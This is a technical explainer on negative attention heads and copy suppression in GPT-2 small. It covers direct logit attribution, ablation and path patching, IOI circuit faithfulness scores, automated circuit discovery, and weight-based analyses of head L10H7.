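# Negative attention heads and copy suppression in language models

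## How direct logit attribution works and what a negative value means

Negative attention heads are parts of a language model that lower the probability of words already present in the text, sometimes including the correct answer. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found two of them in OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 small. They were studying a task called indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes sentences about two people. One such sentence starts "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The correct completion is "Mary", and the two heads reliably lowered its probability.

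Direct logit attribution splits a model's score for a word into the amounts that each part of the model added to it. A negative head is one whose amount is large and below zero. One explanation for such heads is copy suppression, in which earlier parts of the model predict a word that already appears in the text, and a later head attends back to that word and lowers its score. Evidence for copy suppression usually starts with direct logit attribution, but people can easily read too much into a negative value.

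### From text to scores

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, a model outputs a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities for the next token. In the *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the open-source interpretability library TransformerLens, GPT-2 small completes a close variant of the sentence above. It gives "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and "John" 15.35, which the softmax converts to probabilities of 70% and 4.5%.

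Nearly all current language models are transformers, which convert each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small), and then keep one running vector per token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Attention layers move information between positions. They alternate with MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, which are small conventional neural networks), which process each position separately. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output to it. Because layers only add, a later layer can remove an earlier layer's output only by adding the opposite vector.

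An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel and whose outputs add up. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and L10H7 means head 7 of layer 10, counting both from zero. Two separate sets of weights govern each head. The QK (query-key) circuit compares the current position with itself and all earlier positions, and produces attention weights A that sum to one. The OV (output-value) circuit determines what the head writes for whatever it attends to. If x_j is the residual stream at position j, the head's output at position i is

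h_i = Σ_j A_ij · W_OV · x_j

At the last token of the example, "to", a head whose QK circuit attends mostly to "Mary" and whose OV circuit copies will add a vector that raises the logit for "Mary" as the next token. But the QK circuit doesn't determine what the OV circuit writes, so another head can attend to "Mary" just as strongly and lower that logit, as L10H7 does.

The model's last step applies the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one vector W_U[t] for each token t. The logit of t is essentially the dot product of W_U[t] with the final residual stream. This product is large when the two vectors point the same way and negative when they point in opposite directions.

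### Splitting a logit into contributions

Because components only ever add to the stream, the final stream at the last position is a plain sum: the original embedding e, plus every head output h, plus every MLP output m. A dot product with a sum is a sum of dot products, so

logit(t) = (W_U[t]·e + Σ W_U[t]·h + Σ W_U[t]·m) / ρ

Here ρ is the overall size of the stream, and the model divides by it before unembedding. Every component influences ρ a little, so attribution freezes it at its value in the actual run. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that, with this shortcut, attribution in GPT-2 small missed the heads' true direct effects by 49% of the average effect size, compared with 0% in a fine-tuned copy without the division.

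The term W_U[t]·h / ρ is the head's direct logit attribution for token t. The terms should add up to the logit the model produced, so researchers can check the decomposition by comparing the two. Gao and Gao (2026) ran this check in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* on Qwen3-4B, which had to learn made-up labels from examples in its prompt. The sum matched the model's output to within 0.045 on average.

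That output was a logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, and most work on negative heads uses the same quantity. Attributing it means replacing W_U[t] with the difference of two unembedding vectors, W_U[Mary] − W_U[John]. A single logit has no natural zero point, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Taking the difference cancels any such constant. It also cancels the contributions of components that favour names in general and raise "Mary" and "John" equally.

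Across 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as probable as "John". The TransformerLens tutorial gets 3.55 on eight prompts and splits this difference into each head's contribution. Most of the 144 heads contribute almost nothing, a few contribute a lot, and two of the large contributions are negative.

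### Direct, indirect and total effect

A head can affect the answer directly, by writing toward a token's unembedding vector, or indirectly, by writing something that a later component uses. Its total effect combines the two. Suppose one head detects that "John" occurs twice, and a later head uses that signal to attend to "Mary". If the first head writes nothing toward either name, its direct effect on the logit difference is zero, even though its indirect effect is large.

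*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines the total, direct and indirect effects of changing a component's output. The total effect is the change in the logit when every later component recomputes. The direct effect is the change in the logit when all other components keep their original values. The indirect effect is the change in the logit when the component itself keeps its original output but later components take the values they would have had after the change. The paper also derives that direct logit attribution equals the direct effect of replacing an output with zero. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that unembedding a vector cannot measure its indirect effect, and that measuring it requires intervening on the model.

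Direct logit attribution measures only a component's direct effect, so it often misses a great deal. In the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied, direct and total effects did not match in most layers. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct ones. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) reports a similar mismatch for individual components of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and one head with a very large total effect worked mostly through other heads.

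In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of twenty heads that fetch the right label with the outputs the same heads produce on a prompt with the opposite answer. This changed the logit difference by −1.08. When they also froze the inputs of the late attention and MLP layers, so that those layers could not respond to the swap, the change shrank to −0.39. Only about a third of the heads' effect therefore reached the logits directly. Direct logit attribution assigns the rest to the last component that wrote it to the residual stream.

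### Ablation and path patching

Researchers measure a component's total effect by ablation, which means replacing its output with one of several alternatives. For example, they could ablate a head that writes "Mary" at the end of the IOI sentence.

- Zero ablation replaces its output with zeros. This is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the head's usual average.
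- Mean ablation uses the head's average output over many texts. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. The average still carries the information that the head outputs a name, and loses which name.
- Resample ablation uses the head's output on one other text, say a sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie.

The choice of replacement values can determine the result. Gao and Gao kept only the heads they had identified and replaced the other heads' outputs at the final position with averages over ordinary text. The model failed at the task, about as badly as when they kept a random set of heads. When they used averages over closely matched prompts instead, the two sets of heads gave different results.

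Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare an ablation with an attribution in a small example. A head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. Later parts of the model must therefore make up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair.

Path patching replaces a component's output along chosen routes only. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain it with a network of two layers, f0 and f1:

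output = x + f0(x) + f1(x + f0(x))

The input x appears four times on the right, once for each route through the network. Changing only the second x shows the direct effect of f0 on the output, and changing only the last shows the effect of f0 through f1. For IOI, Wang and colleagues patched the direct route from each head to the logits, using the sentences with three random names as the replacement input. Their definition of "direct" is slightly broader than the one in direct logit attribution, because it includes routes through MLP layers and excludes only those through other attention heads.

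Path patching and projection onto the unembedding can still agree well. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared them on a number task and found the same pattern with both, differing only in magnitude.

### Reading a value of −1.2

Suppose a model prefers "Mary" to "John" by a logit difference of 3.3. Direct logit attribution assigns +3.0 of this to a copying head, −1.2 to a head in a later layer, and +1.5 to everything else combined. The negative value means that the later head's direct effect is to reduce the model's preference for "Mary" over "John".

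It might lower "Mary". It might leave "Mary" alone and raise "John". Or it might be cancelling part of what the copying head wrote, in which case it would write nothing if the copying head had written nothing. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such erasure as early as 2021, in heads and neurons that read in a vector and write out its negative. In the simplest version of each case the numbers look like this:

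| What the later head does | Its effect on "Mary" | Its effect on "John" | Logit difference without the later head | Logit difference without the copying head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers "Mary" regardless | −1.2 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| Raises "John" regardless | 0 | +1.2 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| Cancels the copying head | −1.2 | 0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Attributing the logit difference gives −1.2 in every row, but attributing the two logits separately identifies the head that raises "John". In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise looking at individual logits because a change in either one can change the difference. A head can also lower both logits and still score −1.2, for example by lowering "Mary" by 2.0 and "John" by 0.8.

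Attribution alone cannot distinguish a head that lowers "Mary" regardless of the copying head from one that cancels the copying head's output, because they differ only in what they would write if that output changed. Ablating the later head doesn't help, since the logit difference rises to 4.5 either way. One has to remove the copying head and see whether the later head's contribution of −1.2 goes away. If the later head is doing copy suppression, that contribution should at least shrink, and the head should be responding to the prediction of "Mary" by attending to the earlier "Mary" in the text.

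Negative values are also common. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, split the predictions of eighteen models into contributions from components much smaller than heads, down to single neurons and single channels of attention. The contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. Oskin thinks most of this opposing total comes from maintaining the residual stream and has no particular bearing on the answer. So a value of −1.2 on one prompt would be weak evidence of anything. L10H7 and its companion attracted attention because their negative values were large and consistent over a whole class of sentences.

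The sign of an attribution also depends on which token counts as correct. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of any duplicated name. In the IOI sentence the duplicated name is "John" and the correct answer is "Mary", so the component scores +1 and appears to help, although it only suppresses. If the task changes so that the repeated name is correct, the same component scores −1. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes a case in real models where the prompt forbids a word and attention in the last layers lowers that word's logit. The word's attribution is negative, but lowering its logit helps the model follow the instruction.

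This makes task scores awkward to use when a model has negative heads. In the toy case, a researcher could keep the copying head, drop the later head, find only 0.3 of the remaining 1.5, and still recover the full score of 3.3. They could then wrongly conclude that the explanation is complete. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. One proposed remedy is to compare the model's whole output distribution before and after dropping components. This penalises deviations in both directions, but it also picks up much variation unrelated to the task.

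A higher logit difference doesn't necessarily mean a better model. Gao and Gao found 24 heads in Qwen3-4B that lower the logit of whichever label the prompt used most recently. Removing these heads raised the logit difference by 1.39, nearly tripling it, while removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. But without the label-suppressing heads, the model leaned toward whichever label came last in the prompt.

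## Two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the correct name

Wang and colleagues wanted to trace how GPT-2 small completes IOI sentences, from the names in the text to the final prediction. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with everyday places, objects, and names from a list of 100 English first names. The repeated name comes first in the opening clause of some sentences and second in others. GPT-2 small ranked the correct name above the repeated one in 99.3% of cases and gave it an average probability of 49%.

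### Path patching from each head to the logits

For path patching, Wang and colleagues took the replacement outputs from their three-name sentences, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", where no name repeats and no single completion is right. They patched each head at the last token, one head at a time:

1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on its three-name counterpart, and store every head's output from both runs.
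2. Run the IOI sentence again, but give the chosen head its output from the three-name sentence. Hold all the other heads at their original outputs.
3. Let the MLP layers recompute, and read off the new logit difference.

Wang and colleagues averaged the results over more than 200 pairs of sentences. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 lowered the logit difference, so these heads normally raise it. They named these the name mover heads. Patching L10H7 or L11H10 greatly raised the logit difference, and they named these two the negative name mover heads.

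The first evidence for negative heads therefore came from an intervention. Its baseline is the head's output on a sentence about three other people, whereas direct logit attribution uses a baseline of zero. The intervention's "direct" routes include those through MLP layers, so the measured effect of L10H7 includes whatever the MLPs in layers 10 and 11 do with its output, and the measured effect of L11H10 includes what the last MLP does with its output.

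*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that Wang and colleagues treated MLPs as part of the path between heads because IOI mostly requires moving information between tokens, which only attention heads can do. Their own checks only partly support this reasoning. Removing any one MLP after the first did little damage, but removing all of these later MLPs together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name.

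### What the heads write

Wang and colleagues then projected each head's output onto the unembedding vectors of the two names and plotted it against the head's attention to each name. For the name movers, attention to a name correlated positively with output in that name's direction, at above 0.81 over 500 sentences. The negative heads also attend to names, but they write in the opposite direction. The projections skip the model's final normalisation, so they are not in units of logits, but the plots were similar when Wang and colleagues approximated the normalisation.

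The name movers and negative heads attend mostly to the correct name, so these plots can't show what the heads would do with other names. Wang and colleagues tested this with a copy score, which depends on the head's OV circuit, not on where the head attends. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer and multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, as if the head attended only to that position. They then converted the result to logits and checked whether the name was among the top five tokens in the vocabulary. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which it was. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

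A head that lowers names would fail this test, so the negative heads' score, called the negative copy score, is calculated with the sign of the OV matrix reversed. A high score means that the name is usually among the five tokens the head would lower most. The negative heads scored 98%, against 12% for an average head.

These results show that L10H7 and L11H10 have negative attributions because they attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, not because they raise "John" and leave "Mary" unchanged. Later descriptions sometimes get this backwards. *ObserverBench* (2026), which uses the circuit to test predictions about ablations, describes the negative heads as suppressing the competing name. If that were their main effect, removing them would reduce the logit difference, but Wang and colleagues found that it increased.

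The copy score doesn't measure what makes a head attend to a name. A head that always attends to names and lowers them would score as highly as one that attends only to names the model is about to predict. To address this, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) uses path patching to find heads with direct effects, then identifies name movers by a copy score above 10% and copy suppression heads by a separate score.

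### The hedging guess

Wang and colleagues speculated that training might produce heads that work against the right answer because they help the model "hedge", avoiding a high loss when it is wrong. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so the loss is small when a confident prediction is right and very large when it is wrong.

An invented example shows when hedging would reduce the average loss. Suppose a model chooses between only two names, and a negative head lowers its logit difference from 4.5 to 3.3. The probability of the favoured name falls from 98.9% to 96.4%. If the favoured name is right nine times in ten, the average loss falls from 0.46 to 0.37, because each mistake adds less loss. If it is right 99.3% of the time, as on the IOI sentences, the average loss rises from 0.043 to 0.059.

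So the IOI sentences are a poor place to look for a benefit from hedging, and the guess about hedging has to apply to other text. Small changes to the IOI sentences can easily cause mistakes. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time.

The researchers also ran the model on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. The negative heads lowered the correct next token there too, so their effect extends beyond names and ordinary grammar. But copying is always right on such sequences, so this test again shows only how suppression makes predictions worse. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, recorded with three of the researchers, Nanda lists the heads' role outside IOI as an open question, namely whether there are texts on which they help to predict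 the next token.

### The rest of the circuit

The other heads in the circuit determine which name is copied. At the second "John", three duplicate token heads attend to the first "John", and four induction heads attend to the token just after it. The induction heads can find that token because two previous token heads have recorded there that "John" came before it. Both groups signal that "John" is a repeat and where it first occurred. Four S-inhibition heads carry this signal to the last token, where it directs the name movers' attention away from "John". The name movers then give "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. Eight backup heads take over the copying if the name movers are removed. With the three name movers and two negative heads, the circuit in the preprint has 26 heads. The abstract that Wang and colleagues published at ICLR 2023 gives 28, in the same number of classes.

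### A better score without the negative heads

Researchers call such a set of components a circuit. They usually test its faithfulness by ablating everything else and comparing the result with the full model. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated the heads outside their circuit, the logit difference was 87% of the full model's 3.56, a gap of 0.46.

They then scored a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no negative or backup heads, and it came within 0.1 of the full model. By this measure, it was a better explanation than the circuit twice its size, though it left out two of the heads with the largest direct effects.

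The simpler circuit does well because it leaves out both helpful and negative heads, and these omissions partly cancel. According to an appendix to the paper, the 26-head circuit has a logit difference of 4.07 when both negative heads are removed, well above that of the whole model. Putting back only L10H7 lowers it to 3.13, and putting back only L11H10 lowers it to 3.27. The same appendix seems to give 2.62 for the intact circuit, while the main text implies about 3.1, so the two heads together lower the logit difference by somewhere between 1 and 1.5.

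What counted against the simpler circuit was a second test, completeness. If F is the average logit difference, M the model and C the circuit, then

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit. In other words, the circuit and the model should respond alike when they lose the same heads. Suppose K is the three name movers. The full model loses only 5% of its logit difference, because the backup heads step in, but the simpler circuit has no copying heads left. Random choices of K also exposed the simpler circuit, while the 26-head circuit passed both kinds of check.

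This is weaker evidence about the negative heads than it may seem, because K can contain only heads from the circuit being tested. The test of the simpler circuit therefore never removes L10H7 or L11H10, and much of that circuit's failure could be due to its missing backup heads. The 26-head circuit also failed a harder version of the test, in which a greedy search picked heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The gap reached 3.09, and the simpler circuit did about as badly. Three of the four sets of heads that Wang and colleagues list from this search include at least one negative head.

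### Automated searches drop them

Finding the IOI circuit took a lot of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated part of it in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with the whole model and works back from the output. At each step it replaces one connection's value with the value from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the connection if the chosen score gets worse by less than a threshold.

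Deleting a connection from a negative head raises the logit difference. When ACDC scores circuits by logit difference, with higher counted as better, it therefore deletes these connections at every threshold, and Conmy and colleagues never recovered the negative heads this way. Maximizing the logit difference can also produce circuits with a much larger logit difference than the full model has, and some of theirs exceeded 15.

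Their preferred score was KL divergence, which compares whole output distributions, so a missing negative head should worsen the circuit's score. In practice this helped only at very small thresholds. In the paper's main example, with a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads, all of them in Wang and colleagues' circuit and none of them negative. At a threshold of 0.00398 it found L10H7 and L11H10, but it kept 443 connections and included several heads that the manual analysis had not.

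Conmy and colleagues also tried having ACDC match the model's logit difference instead of maximising it. This was unstable, with the partial circuit's logit difference moving between 1.5 and 5.0 during a single run. Whenever it was above the model's value, removing a helpful component brought the two closer, so the algorithm removed components it would have kept at another point in the run.

A search that uses the logit difference misses the negative heads when it counts every rise in that metric as an improvement. Wang and colleagues found the heads with the same metric because they looked for large changes in both directions. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) also used it, and the first pass of its algorithm found all three name movers and both negative heads. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification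 in Language Models* (2024) presents the recovery of negative heads as a key advantage of its method over ACDC.

### How far to trust faithfulness scores

The 87% figure also depends on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues retested the published circuit using different procedures. Wang and colleagues had described connections between particular heads at particular token positions, but had ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit, which is closer to the original claim, the median score was well above 100%. Replacing mean ablation with resample ablation lowered the scores, and so did ablating at every token position.

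A score above 100% means that the isolated circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the whole model does. Removing the negative heads has the same effect, but the circuit tested here included them, and Miller and colleagues didn't trace the excess to particular heads. They did find that scores vary widely between prompts. Some are above 100% and others below, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so high scores can offset low ones in the average.

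Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, argue that researchers had been using the word faithfulness for two different goals. One is to find components that help with a task. The other is to find every component with a strong effect, including harmful ones. They define the score of a circuit C as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is a logit difference, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. They then compute f for circuits of many sizes and summarise the curve in two ways. The first is the area under it, where higher is better. The second is the area between the curve and 1, where lower is better. Leaving out L10H7 improves the first measure, and it worsens the second whenever it pushes f above 1.

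This separates the two goals, but omissions can still cancel each other out because the second measure also uses a logit difference. Competition on the benchmark has also favoured helpful components to some extent. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, improved their circuits partly by prioritising connections with strong positive scores.

KL divergence also has problems. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) swapped some components of published circuits for others and compared variants of equal size. They checked whether the variant with the better KL divergence also gave the model's own answer more often on new prompts. The two measures disagreed for 24.7% of pairs of IOI variants under mean ablation and 6.1% under resample ablation. Geng and colleagues attribute part of this disagreement to the ablation, which changes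 the inputs to the remaining heads.

They also found that the published IOI circuit gives the same answer as the model on 99% of test prompts. This supports the circuit as a whole but is weak evidence about the negative heads, because removing them usually strengthens the model's preference for a name it already favours, without changing its answer.

### Retests in 2026

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, tests six search algorithms by comparing the heads they find with the known IOI circuit. Its list of known head types includes the other six classes but omits the negative name movers, so an algorithm that finds L10H7 gets no credit for it.

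*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) removed 240 combinations of name movers, backup heads and the two negative heads from GPT-2 small and measured the logit difference over 256 pairs of names. Removing the negative heads moved the model toward the correct name, as in the original experiment. The paper also measured how far the effect of removing two groups together differs from the sum of their separate effects, using four sentence frames with the names in both orders. This interaction was largest between the name movers and the negative heads. The size of the negative heads' effect therefore depends on whether the name movers are working, which is hard to reconcile with the heads lowering every name by a fixed amount. It fits the paper's description of heads that lower names earlier components have begun to copy.

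## What head L10H7 does on ordinary text

Making a word less likely when the model has begun to copy it hurts prediction if the copy is right, as it is in the IOI sentences. In *Copy Suppression* (2024; preprint 2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied L10H7 on ordinary text, where a copy is often wrong. They found that the head reduces the model's average loss on OpenWebText, an open-source replication of GPT-2's training data. So the head helps predict the next token on some texts, which Nanda had listed as an open question.

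### Copy suppression in three steps

McDougall and colleagues argue that the main role of L10H7 is copy suppression, which they define in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict that the next token will be one that already appears in the text.
2. The head attends back to the place where that token appeared.
3. The head writes directly against the token, which lowers its logit.

The standard example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with " war" (GPT-2's tokens usually include the space before a word). By layer 10, the residual stream at " and" favours " love" as the next token, a naive copy of the word just before. L10H7 uses this prediction to attend from " and" back to " love". It then adds a vector pointing away from the unembedding vector of " love".

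The head can make " war" more likely just by lowering the logit of " love", because probabilities sum to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that " love" would have had a probability of 40% and " war" 30%, and that the head lowers the logit of " love" by 1.5 and changes nothing else. The probability of " love" falls to 13%, and that of " war" rises to 44%. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report in *All's Fair in Love and Love* that GPT-2 small completes the phrase with " love" instead of " war" when they ablate L10H7.

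The same three steps occur in the IOI task, where the name movers predict "Mary", a copy that happens to be correct. McDougall and colleagues don't explain exactly when the head suppresses a copy or how strongly, so their account doesn't predict how much the head will lower the prediction of a given word in a given text.

Two of the paper's examples from OpenWebText show the head being useful. One page contains the words "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess passwords". After "guess", earlier layers predict " Adobe" again, and L10H7 suppresses it in favour of tokens like " passwords". Another page mentions a tourist area in Beijing and then begins a sentence with "A university in". The wrong copy is " Beijing", and the actual next token is " Northeastern". In both cases the repeated word is wrong but a sensible guess, since a name that has come up once in a text is likely to come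 up again.

### How often the three steps occur together

To find out how typical such examples are, McDougall and colleagues mean-ablated L10H7 and recorded how much the loss rose on each token of the web text. They then sampled from the 5% of completions where the head had helped most. These completions account for half of the head's total benefit. A completion counted as copy suppression if it met three conditions, one for each step:

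- Before L10H7 runs, a token that already appears in the text is among the model's ten most probable next tokens. McDougall and colleagues measured this with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model.
- That token is one of the two in the text that L10H7 attends to most.
- That token is among the ten whose logits L10H7 lowers most.

Of the sampled completions, 80% met all three conditions. The last is strict, because ten tokens are only 0.02% of GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257. But the sample is favourable. It leaves out the other half of the head's benefit, which comes in small amounts from the remaining 95% of completions. It also leaves out the completions where L10H7 makes the prediction worse, which are almost as common as those where it helps.

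The test also relies on attention patterns and direct effects, which could mislead if L10H7 worked mainly through later components. McDougall and colleagues therefore ablated its direct and indirect routes separately. Cutting the direct route to the logits raised the average loss by 0.0102, and cutting the indirect routes raised it by 0.0016. Direct logit attribution thus captures most of this head's effect on the loss, unlike for many other heads.

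That does not show what makes the head attend to " love". The prediction, attention and suppression might occur together for another reason, such as a general tendency to attend to nouns. McDougall and colleagues looked for the cause in the head's weights.

### What the head writes

Consider the simplest case, in which L10H7 puts all its attention on one position and that position holds information about only one token. The weights alone then determine what the head does to every logit. McDougall and colleagues computed this for the whole vocabulary at once with the matrix

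W_U · W_OV · MLP0(W_E)

The factor on the right contains one vector for each token, taken from the output of the first MLP layer. W_OV converts each vector into what the head writes when it attends to that token, and W_U converts the result into logits. The product is a 50,257 × 50,257 matrix. Column i lists the change to every logit when the head attends to token i, before the final division by the size of the residual stream. The diagonal entry in that column is the change to token i's own logit.

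Copying heads have large positive entries on the diagonal, and suppressing heads have large negative ones. Each diagonal entry matters only relative to the rest of its column, because lowering every logit equally doesn't change the probabilities.

Here is an invented version with a vocabulary of three tokens:

| Change in the logit of | Attending to " love" | Attending to " war" | Attending to " in" |
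|---|---|---|---|
| " love" | **−2.0** | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| " war" | −0.3 | **−1.8** | +0.1 |
| " in" | +0.1 | 0.0 | **−0.1** |

In the columns for " love" and " war", the diagonal entry is the lowest by a wide margin, so attending to either word suppresses that word in particular. In the column for " in", the diagonal entry is slightly negative but not the lowest, so attending to " in" suppresses another word more.

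In the real matrix, the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in its column for 84.70% of tokens, and in the lowest 5% (about 2,500 entries) for 98.86%. If the diagonal entries had nothing to do with copying, only about 0.02% would be among the lowest ten. McDougall and colleagues conclude that L10H7 can suppress nearly every token in the vocabulary.

Positions in a real text hold information about their context as well as their own token, so the weights might not predict what the head does on real text. McDougall and colleagues checked this on OpenWebText by taking every pair of positions where L10H7 gave more than 10% of its attention to the earlier one. They applied direct logit attribution to only the part of the head's output that came from the earlier position. In 78.24% of the pairs, the token at that position was among the ten that this part lowered most. The drop from 84.70%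 suggests that context changes the result only a little.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, reached a similar result for names using only the model's weights. They compute a token-by-token matrix for each head and check how often it links pairs of tokens in a known relation, such as a country and its capital. To test for suppression, they reverse the matrix's sign. By this test, both negative heads in GPT-2 small suppress names. But they also found that these two heads and the three name movers each implement many other relations, so L10H7's OV weights probably encode more than suppression of the attended token.

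### Why the first MLP layer stands in for the embedding

Representing each token by its embedding, the vector that the model starts with, works badly in GPT-2 small because the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. If nothing happened between the two, "Obama" after "Barack" would get the same score as "Barack" after "Obama", because both scores would be the dot product of the two words' vectors. A model like this can't properly learn which word follows which, so some early part of GPT-2 small has to change the vectors.

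The first MLP layer seems to be responsible for much of this. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) suggests that the layer acts as a "further embedding", and McDougall and colleagues call its output the effective embedding. They compute this output with the first attention layer switched off, so it depends only on the token itself.

Their evidence that later layers use this output comes from an ablation. They ran the first MLP layer as usual, then subtracted the original embedding from the residual stream. On 3,000 documents, the average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. So the rest of the model performs at least as well without the original embedding, as long as it has the MLP layer's output.

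Wang and colleagues had already made this substitution when they computed their copy scores from the residual stream after the first MLP layer. *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (2024) also reports better results from feeding this layer's output, instead of the token embedding, into a head's OV circuit.

### What the head attends to

A head's OV weights show what it would write if it attended to a token, but it may rarely do so. Elhelo and Geva give the example of L8H11, another head in GPT-2 small, which copies 88% of names when judged by its OV weights. When a prompt ended with "This is a document about" and a name, the head's actual output promoted that name only 23% of the time. In a prompt that listed names with their copies, such as "John->John", the share rose to 92%. The difference came from the head's attention, since its weights were the same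 for both prompts.

Copy suppression makes a specific prediction about attention. L10H7 should attend most to the token that the model currently expects next. To test this, McDougall and colleagues used a second matrix:

W_U · W_QK · MLP0(W_E)

An attention score depends on a query from the current position and a key from the position the head might attend to. Here the query for each row is one token's unembedding vector, which stands for a residual stream that contains only a prediction of that token. The key for each column is one token's effective embedding, as in the OV analysis. Row i therefore gives the head's attention score for every token in the vocabulary when the model predicts token i. McDougall and colleagues scaled all queries and keys to the same length to imitate the normalisation the model applies before each attention layer. They left out the head's bias terms, and this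 made little difference.

If the head attends to the predicted token, the largest score in each row should be on the diagonal. This was true for 95.72% of tokens. In a version of the test that included the biases, the matching token had a median rank of 1 with effective embeddings as keys, but 166 with the original embeddings.

We can combine the two matrices in the three-token example. Suppose the model predicts " love" at the end of "All's fair in love and". In the row for " love", let the score be 4 for " love" and 1 for " in". The head can't attend to " war" because it isn't in the text. If we ignore the other tokens, the softmax gives " love" 95% of the attention and " in" 5%. With the OV entries in the table, the head then lowers " love" by 1.91 and " war" by only 0.28, so " war" gains 1.63 on " love". Real attention is usually more spread out. In the 5% of completions where L10H7 helped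 most, the two tokens it attended to most got 21% each on average.

### Ruling out a simpler explanation

A head might also get a large diagonal, and so pass the test, by looking for earlier copies of the current token instead of responding to predictions. This is possible because GPT-2 small uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so the vector for predicting " love" is also the vector the model starts with when the current token is " love". The duplicate token heads in the IOI circuit look for earlier copies of the current token.

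In "All's fair in love and", a duplicate token head at " and" would attend to any earlier " and", while a copy suppression head should attend to " love".

McDougall and colleagues tested this by putting effective embeddings on the query side too. A query then represents the current token instead of the predicted one. If L10H7 merely matched identical tokens, the diagonal should have stayed on top. Its median rank fell from 1 to about 78. The duplicate token head L3H0 showed the opposite pattern:

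| Head | Median rank of the matching token when the query is a prediction | Median rank when the query is the current token |
|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | 1 | 78 |
| L3H0, a duplicate token head | 1,910 | 2 |

A rank of 78 out of 50,257 is still high, so L10H7 has some tendency to match identical tokens, but it responds far more strongly to a prediction. The name mover heads also handle names but don't show this pattern. Their best median rank with any combination of queries and keys was 561.

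These results are for an idealised query that contains only one prediction. Real queries contain much other information, and McDougall and colleagues found that some of it also affects where the head attends. Using a separate ablation on real text, they estimate that copy suppression explains 76.9% of L10H7's effect on the model's predictions.

Studies using different methods have also found suppression. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into many separate features. It found some features in GPT-2 small's attention layers that suppress the prediction of an earlier token. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) replaced the outputs of heads in two 160-million-parameter versions of Pythia, an open language model. It confirmed that 15 heads in one version and 14 in the other suppress the prediction of a repeated name.

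### Related forms of a word

L10H7 often suppresses more than the exact token it attends to. One page in OpenWebText mentions "America's private prisons" and later contains the words "the biggest private", followed by a dash. After "private", the head attends to " prisons" and suppresses " prison", which the model was about to predict. In a recipe that begins with "Wrap", it suppresses " wrapping" after "carefully".

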